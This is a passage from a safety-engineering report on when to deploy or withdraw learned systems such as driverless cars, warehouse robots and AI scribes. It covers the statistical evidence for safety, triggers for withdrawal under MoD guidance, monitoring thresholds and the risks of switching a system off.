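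Human drivers also make their mistakes separately, while thousands of cars may run the same software, so one fault could affect them all. Adelard makes this point about replacing one large vehicle with several small autonomous ones. The change reduces the harm from any single crash, but may help little if all the vehicles fail together. An average over past years would not include the effects of a later faulty update.

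A more practical problem is establishing that the system is safer. Human drivers have about 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so it takes roughly 40 billion miles to distinguish a fleet that is 10% safer from one that is no better. Human drivers would have about 400 fatal accidents over that distance, and the count in a smaller sample could easily vary by 10% through luck. No trial could be that long, so the difference could only be measured after release.

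A large safety advantage is much easier to demonstrate than a small one. Driving 300 million miles without a fatal accident would show with 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers. A fleet ten times safer than human drivers would have about a three in four chance of driving that far without one. The case against delay is therefore stronger for systems whose advantage can be shown fairly early than for those that are only slightly better than people.

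Operators can learn more quickly from injuries than from deaths, because injuries are far more common. They then need to compare their vehicles' injury rate with that of human drivers on the same roads, at the same hours and in the same weather. They also have to count harm that doesn't appear in collision records, such as the harm caused when a taxi delays a fire engine. Bloomfield and Rushby cite reports by the City of San Francisco of dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis obstructed emergency services.

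The harm caused by delay is a good reason to run trials promptly and to accept some remaining risk when the evidence of a benefit is strong, but the owner still has to produce that evidence. The case for deployment is easier to make when the people who bear the risk also receive the benefit, as with workers who no longer have to handle radioactive waste.

### Decisions to withdraw

California suspended Cruise's driverless cars in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco while trying to pull over. Bloomfield and Rushby think the company's poor initial response probably contributed to the harsh reaction. Such a reaction makes sense on safety grounds because a regulator depends on the company for much of its evidence. If the regulator cannot trust what the company tells it, even a good safety record is unproven.

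A withdrawal can be temporary. Uber, for example, resumed testing nine months after the Tempe crash, with stronger controls.

The decision not to deploy can also be partial. The developers of the nursing tool in Taiwan withdrew their language model only from vital signs. An owner who has analysed each hazard separately can withdraw one function in this way, but would find it harder to know which part to switch off with only an overall accuracy figure.

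### What should trigger withdrawal?

The Ministry of Defence requires a halt if serious harm is happening, if significant harm is imminent or if there is a risk of catastrophe. Teams must also take a system out of use if it behaves outside its acceptable bounds, and keep it out until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The owner has to define those bounds before release, because it is tempting afterwards to explain each incident away. For a learned component, they should cover at least the following evidence:

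- **A failure that the safety case ruled out.** If the argument says that the scanner stops the robot for every obstacle, a single collision with a pallet disproves it, even if nobody is hurt.
- **More failures than the safety case assumed.** This includes failures that the guard caught, because they are common enough to count.
- **A change in conditions.** The system may have left its ODD, or its inputs may have shifted gradually as a camera lens became scratched. Adelard calls gradual shifts of this kind *data drift*.
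- **A missing control.** Staff may have switched off a scanner, or a supervisor may now be watching 50 robots instead of 20.
- **A change that nobody has assessed.** The Ministry of Defence requires teams to evaluate and approve significant changes, including major software changes, before they take effect.

The owner can set a numerical limit for the second of these. Suppose the safety case assumes that the network misses one crossing in 1,000. With 880,000 crossings a year, staff should find about 17 misses a week on the overhead video. If the owner stops the robots whenever staff find 30 or more misses in a week, chance alone will cause a stop about once in seven years. If the miss rate doubles, the chance of a stop in the first week is nearly four in five.

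Counting only the misses that also got past the scanner would be much slower. At one in 100,000 crossings, there would be about nine a year, so the owner might need many months to notice that the rate had doubled. Waiting for injuries would take even longer.

Adelard warns that a wrong but highly plausible output may have no visible symptom, so operators have nothing to report. An owner who relies on complaints would therefore be slow to withdraw an AI scribe that leaves allergies out of medical notes. Regularly checking a random sample of the notes, as suggested earlier for the weld radiographs, would find the problem sooner.

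Withdrawing a system can also go wrong. JSP 936 requires a halt to happen "in a safe manner", which for the robots may only mean parking them. Withdrawal may be harder for a hospital that has used a learned component for five years. Adelard warns that people who rely on such a component can lose the skill to do the work themselves. If the old equipment has also gone, switching the component off may be more dangerous than leaving it on for another week. The owner therefore needs to keep the previous method usable and rehearse the return to it, and should account for that work when first deciding whether to deploy the system.
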